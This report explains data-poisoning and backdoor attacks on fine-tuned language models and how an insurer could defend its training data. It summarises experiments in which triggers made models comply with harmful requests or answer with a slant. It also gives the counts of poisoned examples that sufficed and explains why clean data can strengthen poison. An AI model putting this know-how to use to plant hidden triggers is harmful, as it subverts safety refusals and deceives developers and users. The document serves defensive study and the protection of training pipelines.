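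Alpaca is now several generations old, so its figures are mainly of historical interest. But the researchers also repeated the Biden attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The poisoned model gave negative answers 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

### Requests the model would otherwise refuse

Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that normally refuses harmful requests. Their poisoned examples showed it complying when a trigger phrase followed the request. They examined one resulting model in detail, which had trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. When a similar phrase replaced the trigger, it still refused 93% of the time.

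General benchmarks were again a poor way to detect poisoning. The poisoned model's score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but a model fine-tuned without poison fell further, to 50%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the lack of multiple-choice questions in the training data.

Attackers can also use poisoned examples to extract other contributors' training data from the finished model, which is the attacker's aim in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* and *Loss Landscape Poisoning*. All the effects described here concern text, but a poisoned agent could also take harmful actions.

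### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues are better known for their experiment on pretraining, the initial training of a model on a huge body of general text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of that text. For a large model, even 0.1% is an enormous amount, so the attack looked impractical.

To find out whether the percentage of poisoned documents mattered, the team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, at the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, the team also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable.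 A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this made almost no difference to the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

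The figure of 250 is not a safety limit for fine-tuning data, because it comes from pretraining models from scratch and the insurer will be adjusting a finished model. The poisoned documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, far longer than a typical claims summary. The team chose a crude behaviour, producing gibberish, because they could measure it before a model had learned to follow instructions. The failure of 100 documents in pretraining does not show that 100 fine-tuning examples are harmless, since 100 were enough in the Llama experiment.

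### The same question in fine-tuning

The team then varied the amount of clean data in fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they went from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, with the poison shuffled in at random, and ran each setting five times. The poison count again mattered far more than the fraction. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count:

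success rate = 0.86 / n^(0.86^β)

As β grows, the exponent 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, so the size of the dataset matters less and less. By this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The formula is only a convenient description of the curves, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit too. This one can't give a success rate above 86%, although the model they examined in detail reached 96%.

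The researchers repeated the refusal experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, but the attack took more of them than it did on Llama. The researchers couldn't tell why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models.

In a separate test on GPT-3.5-turbo, the trigger made the model answer English questions in German. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the success rate to pass 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate had a much larger effect than dataset size. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed fell from 90 at the lowest learning rate tested to 20 at the highest.

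Other studies have found that the fraction of poisoned data does matter. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found this in *Phantom Transfer* for poison that transfers a diffuse sentiment. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier cases. In one, an attack on human ratings of a model's answers failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. In the other, a model stopped picking up a bias from its teacher once a quarter of its training data came from an unbiased teacher.

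### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which poison had almost no effect until they added clean data. They named this "homeopathic learning", after the pseudoscience that claims to strengthen remedies by diluting them.

In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up habits that aren't visible in the text. This can happen if both started from the same base model. In the main experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Every prompt included the user name Michael. The responses were plain lists with no German words. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists and asked it everyday questions. A person writing lists by hand couldn't produce this effect, so the experiment mainly concerns data written by models.

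The model never answered in German when it was trained on 5,000 of the poisoned lists alone. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which responded to prompts with other names or no name and were written without the German instruction. With these added, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

More data also means more training steps, so the team checked whether the extra steps explained the result. They trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for just as long, and the rate stayed at 0%. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones never raised the rate above 4%.

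They also held the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. An all-clean dataset gave 0%, one with 30% poison gave 58.7%, and an all-poison one gave 0%. A second set of runs reached only 36.7% with 30% poison, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

The effect does not depend on subliminal learning. In another test, prompts from Michael asked for the name of a bird, and the answers were obsolete names from an 1838 book. With 600 of these examples, Qwen3-8B wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to Michael on unrelated questions. When the team added 20,000 examples in which other users received current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%. The AI judge that scored these answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that it had passed from a second model, and only 55.5% had the style. The 71.9% figure may therefore be too high,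 but the judge's leniency is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

A small image classifier behaved similarly. The researchers put a white patch on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. When they put the patch on other digits, the classifier answered 7 in 9.8% of cases if it had been trained without the clean pictures and in 60.5% if it had been trained with them. All runs had the same number of training steps.

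The poison worked only when at least some of the clean data resembled it. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers brought the German rate to 0%. Replacing half lowered the rate, but usually not to zero. Removing the names from every prompt also brought it to 0%, because the model could then no longer distinguish the two kinds of list.

The attack also needed a minimum amount of poison. Among 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 produced a rate of 18% and 1,500 produced 70%. Near this minimum, adding clean data weakened the attack, as one would normally expect. With 500 poisoned lists, the effect nearly vanished as the number of clean lists rose from 25,000 to 200,000, at which point most training batches contained no poison.

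Clean data can also hide a behaviour without strengthening it much. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, after which the model gave harmful or hostile answers to 19% to 25% of unrelated questions. Adding 30,000 ordinary examples reduced this to between 3% and 6%, about the level of the original model. But when the risky examples carried a system prompt that the ordinary ones lacked, the model still gave such answers about half the time under that prompt, and almost never without it. A developer who diluted a suspicious dataset and tested the model only without that system prompt would have concluded that the dilution had worked.

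### Why contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with ridge regression, a statistical method that predicts an outcome from weighted features and penalises large weights. Here the outcome is the unwanted trait, such as answering in German. One feature represents the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the other represents the trigger (the name Michael).

In the poisoned examples the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data doesn't show which one goes with the trait. The task fills the whole prompt while the trigger is a single word, so the task feature is much larger and needs only a small weight to account for the trait. Because training penalises large weights, the model ties the trait mostly to the task. The task involves number lists, so the trait doesn't appear when a tester asks everyday questions. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without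 the trait, makes the model tie the trait to the trigger instead.

The share of the trait that the model shows on an everyday question containing the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data on the same task. The constants a and c express how strongly the penalty holds back the task weight and the trigger weight. The researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task, it is about 0.76. They picked the constants to show the shape of the curve, so the closeness to the measured 72% proves nothing.

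A toy case makes the mechanism easier to follow. Let the task feature be 3, the trigger feature 1 and the trait 1, and let the penalty be vanishingly small. The poisoned examples then require

3 × (task weight) + 1 × (trigger weight) = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy this, and the penalty selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares. Using only the trigger requires a trigger weight of 1, which gives a sum of 1. Using only the task requires a task weight of 1/3, which gives a sum of about 0.11. The smallest possible sum is 0.10, with a weight of 0.3 on the task and 0.1 on the trigger. A prompt with the trigger but not the task then scores only 0.1, so the trait hardly shows.

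Adding clean examples with a task feature of 3, no trigger and no trait forces the task weight to 0, because 3 × (task weight) must equal 0. Only a trigger weight of 1 can then explain the poisoned examples, so a prompt with the trigger alone scores 1. The poisoned examples are unchanged, but their effect on such a prompt is ten times as large as before.

Measurements inside the models fit this account. The researchers measured how an explicit instruction to answer in German changes Qwen3-8B's internal activity. The name Michael produced about 80% of that change in a model trained on the mixture, but about 14% in a model trained only on poison, where other names produced about half as much as Michael.

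The regression does not explain all the results. It implies that poisoned examples alone should never be enough, yet a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German habit from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones. Clarke and colleagues offer the regression as a hypothesis. Their language experiments also used only two small models, nearly always fine-tuned with LoRA.

### Clean examples with and without the trigger

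Yan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They kept about 260 slanted examples about Joe Biden in Alpaca's data and added unslanted examples about him. The share of negative answers fell from 44.5% to 13.0%.

The two results are compatible because the added examples contained the trigger only in the Alpaca experiment. There, the trigger is the topic, so every honest example about Biden pairs it with a normal response. The clean number lists never mentioned Michael. In the toy case, honest and poisoned examples with the trigger both have features 3 and 1, but the honest ones have a trait of 0 and the poisoned ones a trait of 1. No weights can fit both. The best compromise is the average, so equal numbers of each give a score of 0.5.

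The Alpaca figures come close to this simple averaging:

| Honest examples about Biden added to about 260 poisoned ones | Negative answers measured by Yan and colleagues | Negative answers if the slant fell in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| 260 | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| 390 | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| 520 | 13.0% | 14.8% |

The match is partly luck. In the same researchers' Python experiment, 520 honest examples cut the rate from 29.3% to 1.2%, far below the 9.8% that averaging would predict.

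This helps to settle whether the number or the fraction of poisoned examples matters. The fraction of trigger-containing examples that are poisoned seems to matter. The poisoned fraction of the whole dataset is mostly irrelevant, because most examples have nothing to do with the trigger. In the experiments where only the number mattered, every example containing the trigger was poisoned, however much clean data the researchers added.

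| Behaviour | Model | Poisoned examples and dataset size | Honest examples with the same trigger, topic or task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen content in poems (Sun and colleagues) | 12 models, 2 to 32 billion parameters | 10 in 1,010 | None | 38.8% on average |
| Negative answers about Joe Biden (Yan and colleagues) | Alpaca 7B | 520 in about 52,000 | 7 | 44.5% |
| Negative answers about Joe Biden, with honest examples added (Yan and colleagues) | Alpaca 7B | About 260 in about 52,000 | About 520 | 13.0% |
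| Compliance with harmful requests (Souly and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 in 1,000 | None | 96% in one model |
| Answers in German (Souly and colleagues) | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 in 1,000 to 100,000 | None | Above 80% |
| Answers in German, poison alone (Clarke and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 5,000 in 5,000 | None | 0% |
| Answers in German, clean lists added (Clarke and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 5,000 in 105,000 | None | 72.0% |

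In the Llama experiment, every poisoned example came with a refusal that lacked the trigger, so the data included some contrast from the start. The rest of the clean data was ordinary questions. If the regression account is right, these questions were too unlike the poisoned examples to strengthen their effect, and couldn't weaken it because they never contained the trigger. That may partly explain why adding 100 times as many made so little difference.

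### One hundred examples in 20,000

The danger to the insurer depends on what the worker uses as a trigger. Suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 letters report water damage, and that the vendor hands out letters at random. About 10 of the worker's 100 letters would then report water damage. If the worker slanted those 10 summaries and the other 1,990 or so were honest, 0.5% of the water-damage summaries would be slanted. If the worker could choose all 100 letters and picked only ones about water damage, the share would still be only about 5%. Going by the Alpaca results, the honest summaries should suppress most of the effect, although that experiment never tested such a lopsided mix.

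The risk is much greater if the worker ties the recommendation to a feature that no other letter contains. Every example with that feature would then be poisoned, and the other 19,900 could do little to counteract them. They might even help the attacker, since they show the model the same task without the trigger or the recommendation. One hundred examples is within the range that worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo. The insurer should therefore assume that one worker could plant a simple backdoor if nobody caught the examples before training.

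We can't tell from these experiments how likely such an attack would be to work. None of them tested putting a firm's name into insurance summaries, and the result would depend on the insurer's base model, learning rate and number of epochs.

The German experiment doesn't establish a safe number of poisoned examples either. Its minimum of about 500 applied to lists that showed no visible sign of the trait, with a batch size of 128. A summary that openly recommends a firm teaches the behaviour far more directly.

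The insurer also can't clear the worker by fine-tuning a model on the 100 examples alone and finding nothing wrong, because the number lists would have passed that test. A fairer test is to compare the insurer's assistant with one trained without the worker's data, as described in the threat model.

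## Deciding whose data to accept and keeping records of it

The insurer may never recognise a well-made poisoned summary by reading it, but it can decide who writes the examples, how many each person contributes and who may change them afterwards. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries say in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a guide issued in March 2026, that preventing problems with training data often works better than detecting them. The guide gives no measurements to support this. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and suggests reducing the risk through measures that include access controls and ways to verify where a dataset came from.

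### Ranking sources by accountability

The insurer first lists its data sources. For each source, it asks whether it could name the person who wrote a given example and what it could do if that person had cheated.

Staff rank highest, because the insurer knows their names and can discipline them. The vendor's workers come next, because the insurer can reach them only through the vendor. Contributors to the public dataset rank lowest, because they have no obligations to the insurer and may have left only an account name.

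Since customers wrote the letters that staff summarised, the list should give the author of the prompt and the author of the response separately.

The ranking measures accountability, not quality, so an anonymous volunteer may still write better summaries than a bored employee. The insurer uses the ranking to decide where to focus its reviewers' time and which subjects each source may cover. A low-ranked source should never be the only one to cover a subject, because honest examples on the same topic can weaken the effect of poisoned ones. The insurer could also reserve the riskiest examples for staff, such as every summary that names a repair firm.

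Public datasets deserve particular suspicion. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of a list of security risks from the non-profit software security group OWASP, describes a hypothetical attack much like the one the insurer fears. The attacker poisons a public dataset so that models fine-tuned on it subtly favour certain companies.

Public datasets often have poor records of who created their data. A 2024 audit of 1,858 widely used fine-tuning datasets found that more than 70% lacked licence information, according to tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tuning Corpus Is a Codebase. Stop Shipping It Through a Bucket*, a practitioner's opinion piece. A publisher who omits the licence is unlikely to have checked who created the data, although a licence doesn't itself record authorship.

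The insurer should therefore test whether it needs the 2,000 public examples by training one model with them and one without, then comparing the two on letters that its own staff have summarised. If the public examples make no clear difference, the insurer would lose little by leaving them out, and doing so would remove the least accountable authors from the dataset.

### Fixing the exact version of each dataset

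A dataset can change after the insurer has approved it. A colleague may correct a few summaries, the vendor may send a new file under the old name, or an intruder may edit the stored copy. To detect such changes, the insurer calculates a cryptographic hash of each file when it arrives.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, the string is 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string. Changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Just before training, the insurer calculates the hash again. If it matches the hash from when the file arrived, the file hasn't changed.

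The hash depends on every byte, and just saving the file in another program can change the hash, so the insurer should settle on one export format. It should also hash each example separately, because a hash of the whole file can't show which of the 20,000 examples changed.

Hashes matter even more for public datasets that consist of a list of web addresses, because the material at those addresses can change after publication. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, describes how an attacker can buy expired domains from such a list and replace their content. Buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and for one large image collection cost as little as $60. The agencies want publishers to supply a hash for every item, and downloaders to discard any item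 that doesn't match its hash.

A hash does not identify the sender. An intruder who can replace a file on the vendor's website can probably also replace the hash published next to it. A digital signature solves this problem. The vendor keeps a private key secret and gives the insurer the matching public key. The vendor signs the file's hash with the private key, and the insurer checks the signature with the public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly this file. That person should be an employee of the vendor, but could be someone who stole the key.

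The NSA recommends that the original data carry a digital signature, that anyone who later changes it sign the revised version, and that the developer sign the dataset when ingesting it. It also advises using quantum-resistant signature standards.

Hashes and signatures don't show that the content is honest. If the dishonest worker slants 10 summaries on Monday and the vendor signs the delivery on Friday, the signature is genuine and every hash matches, but the 10 summaries are still poisoned. NCSC-NZ notes that hashes and signatures can't be used to detect changes made before publication. They protect the insurer against tampering with the file in transit or in storage, but not against the people who wrote it.

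### A record for every example

To know who those authors were, the insurer needs a provenance record, which states who made each example, when and how, and what anyone has changed since. For one of the vendor's examples it might look like this:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Example | V-31-064 |
| Source | Labelling vendor, fourth delivery |
| Author of the response | Worker 31; the vendor holds the name |
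| Author of the prompt | A customer; staff removed the personal details |
| Software used | None declared |
| Subject | Water damage |
| Submitted | 9 March, 14:12; hash 5be1…07ac |
| Changed | 11 March, by the vendor's reviewer 4, who shortened the second sentence; hash c93d…41f8; signed by reviewer 4 |
| Accepted | 16 March, by the insurer's data editor |
| Used in | Dataset version 1.3; second release of the assistant |

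The "changed" entry protects worker 31 from blame for anything that reviewer 4 inserted. The insurer should also keep the text from before the change. The NSA advises storing every lasting change to a piece of data as a new entry, noting what changed, and leaving the old entry in place.

The last line connects the example to the models trained on it, which the insurer will need if it later discovers poison.

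Someone who can alter the data may also be able to alter the record of it. The NSA therefore recommends a signed, append-only record, in which people can add entries but can't change old ones unnoticed. One way to build it is to include each entry's hash in the next entry. If somebody then rewrites entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. A person who controlled the whole record could recalculate every hash from the changed entry on, so the insurer should regularly send the newest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. The NSA also wants developers to check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the database.

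Some entries in the record depend on the contributor's honesty. Worker 31 declared using no software, but could have pasted in a chatbot's summary or let a friend write it. The insurer can verify which account submitted the example and what happened to it afterwards, but little else. It can still require a complete record for every example and hold back any that lacks one.

Keeping a record for each example is more than many organisations are used to. NCSC-NZ asks them to keep an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the parts of an AI system. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* recommends using a tool such as CycloneDX, a standard format for such inventories, to track where data came from and how it changed. If an inventory listed the vendor's 6,000 examples as one item, it would help the insurer replace the vendor but not find worker 31.

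### Limiting how much one person can contribute

The vendor's quota of 100 examples per worker already caps each worker's contribution, but how much this limits the damage depends on who the attacker is.

| Who turns against the insurer | Most examples they could poison | Share of the dataset | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 100 | 0.5% | The cap |
| Three colluding workers, or one person with three accounts | 300 | 1.5% | The cap and the number of accounts |
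| The publisher of the public dataset | 2,000 | 10% | The size of the download |
| The vendor, or an intruder in its systems | 6,000 | 30% | The size of the order |

The cap doesn't restrain the vendor, because the vendor assigns the worker numbers and could invent all 60 workers. To lower the figure of 6,000, the insurer would also have to limit how many examples each vendor supplies, for instance by ordering 3,000 from each of two vendors with separate owners and staff.

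The insurer should also count how many examples each of its own employees wrote. If 20 people wrote the 12,000 staff examples, each wrote 600 on average, six times what a vendor's worker may submit. The insurer may reasonably trust its staff more, but it should decide that knowingly.

### Why the cap needs a number and a percentage

A cap set only as a percentage allows more examples as the dataset grows. A cap of half a percent allows 100 examples in a dataset of 20,000 and 500 in a dataset of 100,000. The extra clean data might not offset the extra poison, since Souly and colleagues found that attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

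An absolute cap has the opposite weakness. If the insurer first trained a trial version on 2,000 examples, a worker with 100 of them would supply 5% of the data. The insurer can apply both limits and use whichever is lower:

cap = the smaller of 100 and 0.5% × (size of the dataset)

This gives 10 examples per worker for the trial version and 100 for any dataset of 20,000 or more.

Neither limit prevents a worker from dominating a narrow subject. If the dataset held only 80 letters about damaged boats, one worker could write all 80 summaries and stay under the cap, leaving no honest summaries of such letters to counteract any poison. The insurer should therefore also limit each person's share of a subject, say to a tenth, and have the vendor distribute letters at random. These measures won't help against a trigger the worker invents.

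PoisonForge used only 10 poisoned examples, so 100 is not a safe number. A cap on each worker's examples that was low enough to rule out such attacks would be hard to manage, because with a limit of 9 each, the vendor would need 667 workers to write 6,000 examples.

Lower caps also bring in more strangers. Suppose, for illustration, that one worker in a thousand is dishonest. With 60 workers writing 100 examples each, the chance that at least one is dishonest is about 6%. With a cap of 20, the vendor would need 300 workers, and the chance would be about 26%. The average number of examples written by dishonest people would be the same (6 out of 6,000), but the insurer would face more attackers on average, each with 20 examples rather than 100.

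A cap is still useful. An attacker who needs several hundred examples has to recruit accomplices or open extra accounts, which others may notice. And if the insurer stops trusting one worker, it can drop that worker's data and lose only 100 examples.

### False accounts

All of this assumes that each account belongs to a different person. In an open volunteer project, a new account may need only an email address, so an attacker can get round a lower cap by opening more accounts, perhaps 50 in an afternoon.

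Identity checks make it harder for an attacker to open extra accounts. The vendor can check an identity document, hold a short video call, and refuse to pay two workers through the same bank account. The attacker then has to find another person for every extra 100 examples, although these checks don't stop real people from colluding, selling their accounts or losing their passwords to a thief.

If nobody has checked identities, the insurer should count all the unverified accounts as one contributor and apply the cap to their combined total. The 2,000 public examples would then be 20 times the cap of 100. The insurer would have to take only 100 of them, find out who wrote the rest, or make a deliberate exception and screen them more strictly. If the vendor won't confirm that its 60 workers are 60 different people, the insurer should also count the vendor's 6,000 examples as coming from one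 contributor.

NSA applies similar reasoning to data collected from the web. In its example, a developer trusts a picture's caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, because an attacker would then have to control many sites. The approach works only if the websites have different owners.

### A second person for every change

The cap does not protect against someone who can edit the finished file. An employee with permission to overwrite it can change all 20,000 examples. The most direct protection is to require a second person to approve every change to the file.

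tianpan.co argues for treating training data the way software teams commonly treat program code. Each addition or edit should arrive as a list of differences from the previous version, with a named author, a written reason and an approver. Permission to write examples should be separate from permission to add them to the training set. Some labelling tools save an annotator's work straight into the customer's training data without anyone at the customer reviewing it first.

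A list of differences also shows deletions, which a reviewer would miss by reading only the remaining examples. It can't show examples that the vendor left out before delivery. To find those, the insurer has to compare the delivery with its order, subject by subject.

The approver must be independent of the author. A vendor's reviewer who approves a colleague's work technically satisfies the rule, but someone who controls the vendor controls both people. An employee of the insurer should therefore approve the vendor's deliveries.

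Reviewing changes takes much less time than reading everything. At a minute per example, reading the vendor's 6,000 examples would take 100 hours, while reviewing a weekly list of 50 edits would take less than one. An article on tianpan.co suggests starting with one source and one reviewer. It predicts, without giving figures, that the review will cause less delay and catch more problems than the team expects.

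### What to write into the supplier's contract

The insurer has no contract with the 60 workers, so it must get most of these protections through the vendor. NCSC-NZ advises agreeing on security requirements with suppliers early and putting them in the contract. It lists audit rights among the possible terms.

A right to inspect a data vendor should cover the workers' identities and the edit log. The vendor may not want to hand over names, and privacy law may restrict it. An independent auditor could check the names instead and tell the insurer only whether 60 numbers correspond to 60 people. tianpan.co also recommends asking a vendor for an outside audit of its security controls, a named person responsible for each batch, and a way to withdraw one annotator's contributions later. A vendor that doesn't record who wrote what can't withdraw one annotator's work, so the insurer should ask about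 this before signing.

The contract should also say when the vendor must notify the insurer. NCSC-NZ wants suppliers to report incidents when they discover them, but sets no deadline, so the insurer needs to name one. The contract should define an incident broadly, because a vendor would probably report a break-in like the one at Mercor but might treat the dismissal of a worker who shared an account as an internal matter, even though the insurer would want to know about it. The duty to notify should last for as long as the insurer uses a model trained on the data, which may be years after the last delivery.

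Subcontracting can undo the other terms. If the vendor passes 2,000 of the 6,000 examples to another company, the vendor may never have met some of the workers whose numbers appear in its records. The insurer can require the vendor to ask permission before subcontracting, impose the same terms on the subcontractor and name it in the provenance records.

The NSA suggests that developers also consider requiring a formal certificate that the supplier's systems are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this certificate, because a supplier that has never looked for poisoned data can sign it truthfully. A more useful certificate would state which checks the supplier carried out and what it found.

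A contract gives the vendor a reason to be careful and gives the insurer a claim for compensation. But it may not deter the worker who wants to promote a repair firm, because the worker may never see it.

### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

The advice from OWASP, NIST and the security agencies is voluntary, fairly new and still changing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes the March 2026 guide as a revision and expansion of an earlier publication. NCSC-NZ leaves each organisation to prioritise measures according to its own risks.

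The official documents differ on how common poisoning is. NCSC-NZ states that adversaries are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but identifies none of them. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases it cites are attacks on Tay, Gmail and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from what users submitted. The insurer trains on a fixed dataset, so these cases are weak evidence of how likely an attack on it would be.

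Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems to take, "where appropriate", technical "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" that try to manipulate the training dataset. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, names data poisoning explicitly but doesn't mention hashes, caps or any other particular method. A non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that the solutions should suit the system's risks and context.

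The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force from 27 July moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education and credit assessment. For high-risk AI built into products, Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 15 is in section 2.

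The claims assistant probably falls outside the high-risk category, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and this assistant summarises letters about burst pipes and stolen bicycles. An insurer that used the same methods to build a model that prices health policies would have to meet the 2027 deadline.

### Which advice rests on evidence

| Measure | Who recommends it | What supports it |
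|---|---|---|
| Checking files against hashes | NSA, NIST | Strong evidence that it detects altered files; no protection against a dishonest author |
| Signed changes and append-only records | NSA | Established security practice |
| Tracking where data came from | OWASP, NIST, NSA, NCSC-NZ | Security practice; needed to trace an example to its author |
| A cap per contributor | Neither of OWASP's entries, nor NCSC-NZ | An inference from experiments on the number of poisoned examples |
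| Approval by a second person | tianpan.co | Practice in software development |
| Vetting, auditing and notification | OWASP, NCSC-NZ | Practice in managing suppliers |
| Adding more clean data | NSA | Mixed experimental results |

The documents cite no trial comparing how many poisoned examples got past developers who adopted these procedures and developers who did not. Such a trial would be hard to arrange because known attacks by contributors are so rare. The main reasons to keep records and require a second approval are that both take little effort and have other uses, such as correcting ordinary mistakes.

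Adding clean data is the recommendation that needs the most caution. NSA suggests that if only a few examples are poisoned, developers can outnumber them with clean ones so that the model "forgets" them. Yan and colleagues' results support this only when the added examples are honest ones on the poisoned topic, and Clarke and colleagues found that other clean data can strengthen the poison's effect. If the insurer has money for another 5,000 examples, they should be on subjects that only one or two people have covered so far.

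## Screening examples before training

The vendor has delivered its 6,000 examples with a record of who wrote each one. Some of the summaries are poisoned, but the records can't show which, so the insurer has to examine the data. Screening means checking examples before training and removing or holding back suspicious ones. The simplest checks need only a short script, while the most demanding need the base model's weights and a powerful graphics processor.

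A check's detection rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean examples it flags. Judging a check requires both rates, because a check that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

### Duplicates and unusual words

An attacker usually needs many examples of the same behaviour, and the repetition can leave traces in the text. A script can find exact duplicates by comparing hashes. For near-duplicates, it can split each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and calculate

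overlap = (runs found in both texts) / (runs found in either text)

If two summaries of different letters overlap by 80%, someone should find out why. This check would catch a worker who pasted the same three sentences about a repair firm into every summary. It would also flag honest workers whose very short summaries reuse a stock phrase.

A word-frequency check compares how often each word occurs in the data and in a reference collection. Draganov and colleagues divided the first count by the second and flagged examples with unusually high ratios. The check caught every example of an older backdoor whose trigger was a made-up word, and flagged no clean examples. With a clean version of the data as its reference, it found all the poisoned examples in one dataset with subtler poison and missed all of them in another.

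The insurer can compare each worker's summaries with everyone else's. If a firm's name appears in 10 of one worker's 100 summaries and in none of the other 19,900 examples, it will be near the top of the list. Comparing worker by worker matters because 10 mentions among 20,000 examples are easy to miss. The script should count names and short phrases as well as single words. Even then, it can't detect a trigger made of common words, or a slant that a worker expresses differently each time.

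A more general check flags improbable text, which has high perplexity. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes tests in which filters based on high perplexity or high training loss found few poisoned examples at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

### Reading a random sample

An employee who spends a minute on each example can read 500 in a little over eight hours. If 100 of the 20,000 examples are poisoned, each has a 2.5% chance of being in a random sample of 500. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

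1 − (1 − 500/20,000)^100 = 1 − 0.975^100 ≈ 92%

A sample of 500 summaries will contain two or three poisoned examples on average, but the reader also has to recognise them. A summary that recommends a repair firm may look like a detail from the customer's letter, or like a worker trying to be helpful. The repeated appearance of the same firm is suspicious, but a reader who sees it twice in 500 summaries may not notice. If the reader recognises one poisoned example in five, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 39%.

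The 92% also depends on the attacker using 100 examples. If the attacker used 10, as in PoisonForge, a sample of 500 would contain at least one of them only 22% of the time, and the reader could still miss it.

The insurer can improve these odds by reading eight examples from each of the vendor's 60 workers, which takes about as long as reading 500 at random. If one worker had poisoned 10 of their 100 examples, this sample would have a 58% chance of containing at least one of them. The public dataset and the staff examples would need separate samples.

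It also helps to show the reader the letter next to the summary and ask specific questions, such as whether the summary names a company that the letter doesn't mention, or gives advice when the task is only to summarise. There is little evidence on how much such questions help, and Draganov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally test human reviewers.

### Language models as judges and rewriters

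A language model can act as a judge, reading all 20,000 examples and rating each one against written instructions. The insurer needs no access to the judge's weights, so customers of hosted services can also use this check. Draganov and colleagues tried two versions. In the simpler one, the judge first read 1,000 examples and listed suspicious themes, then removed examples that matched them. It caught every example of the backdoor with the made-up word, but it also flagged 7.8% of a dataset with no poison.

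The judge did better when the researchers told it exactly what to look for. It then caught all the poisoned examples in both of the subtler datasets, including the one that the word counts had missed, with almost no false alarms. A real defender doesn't know the attack in advance, but the insurer knows what a claims summary should never do. It can ask the judge whether a summary recommends a company or makes a claim that isn't in the letter, which is much easier to answer than whether an example is suspicious.

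A judge that reads examples one at a time has the same weakness as a human reader, because it can't detect that the same firm appears in 10 summaries. The insurer can partly correct this by giving the judge all of one worker's summaries together.

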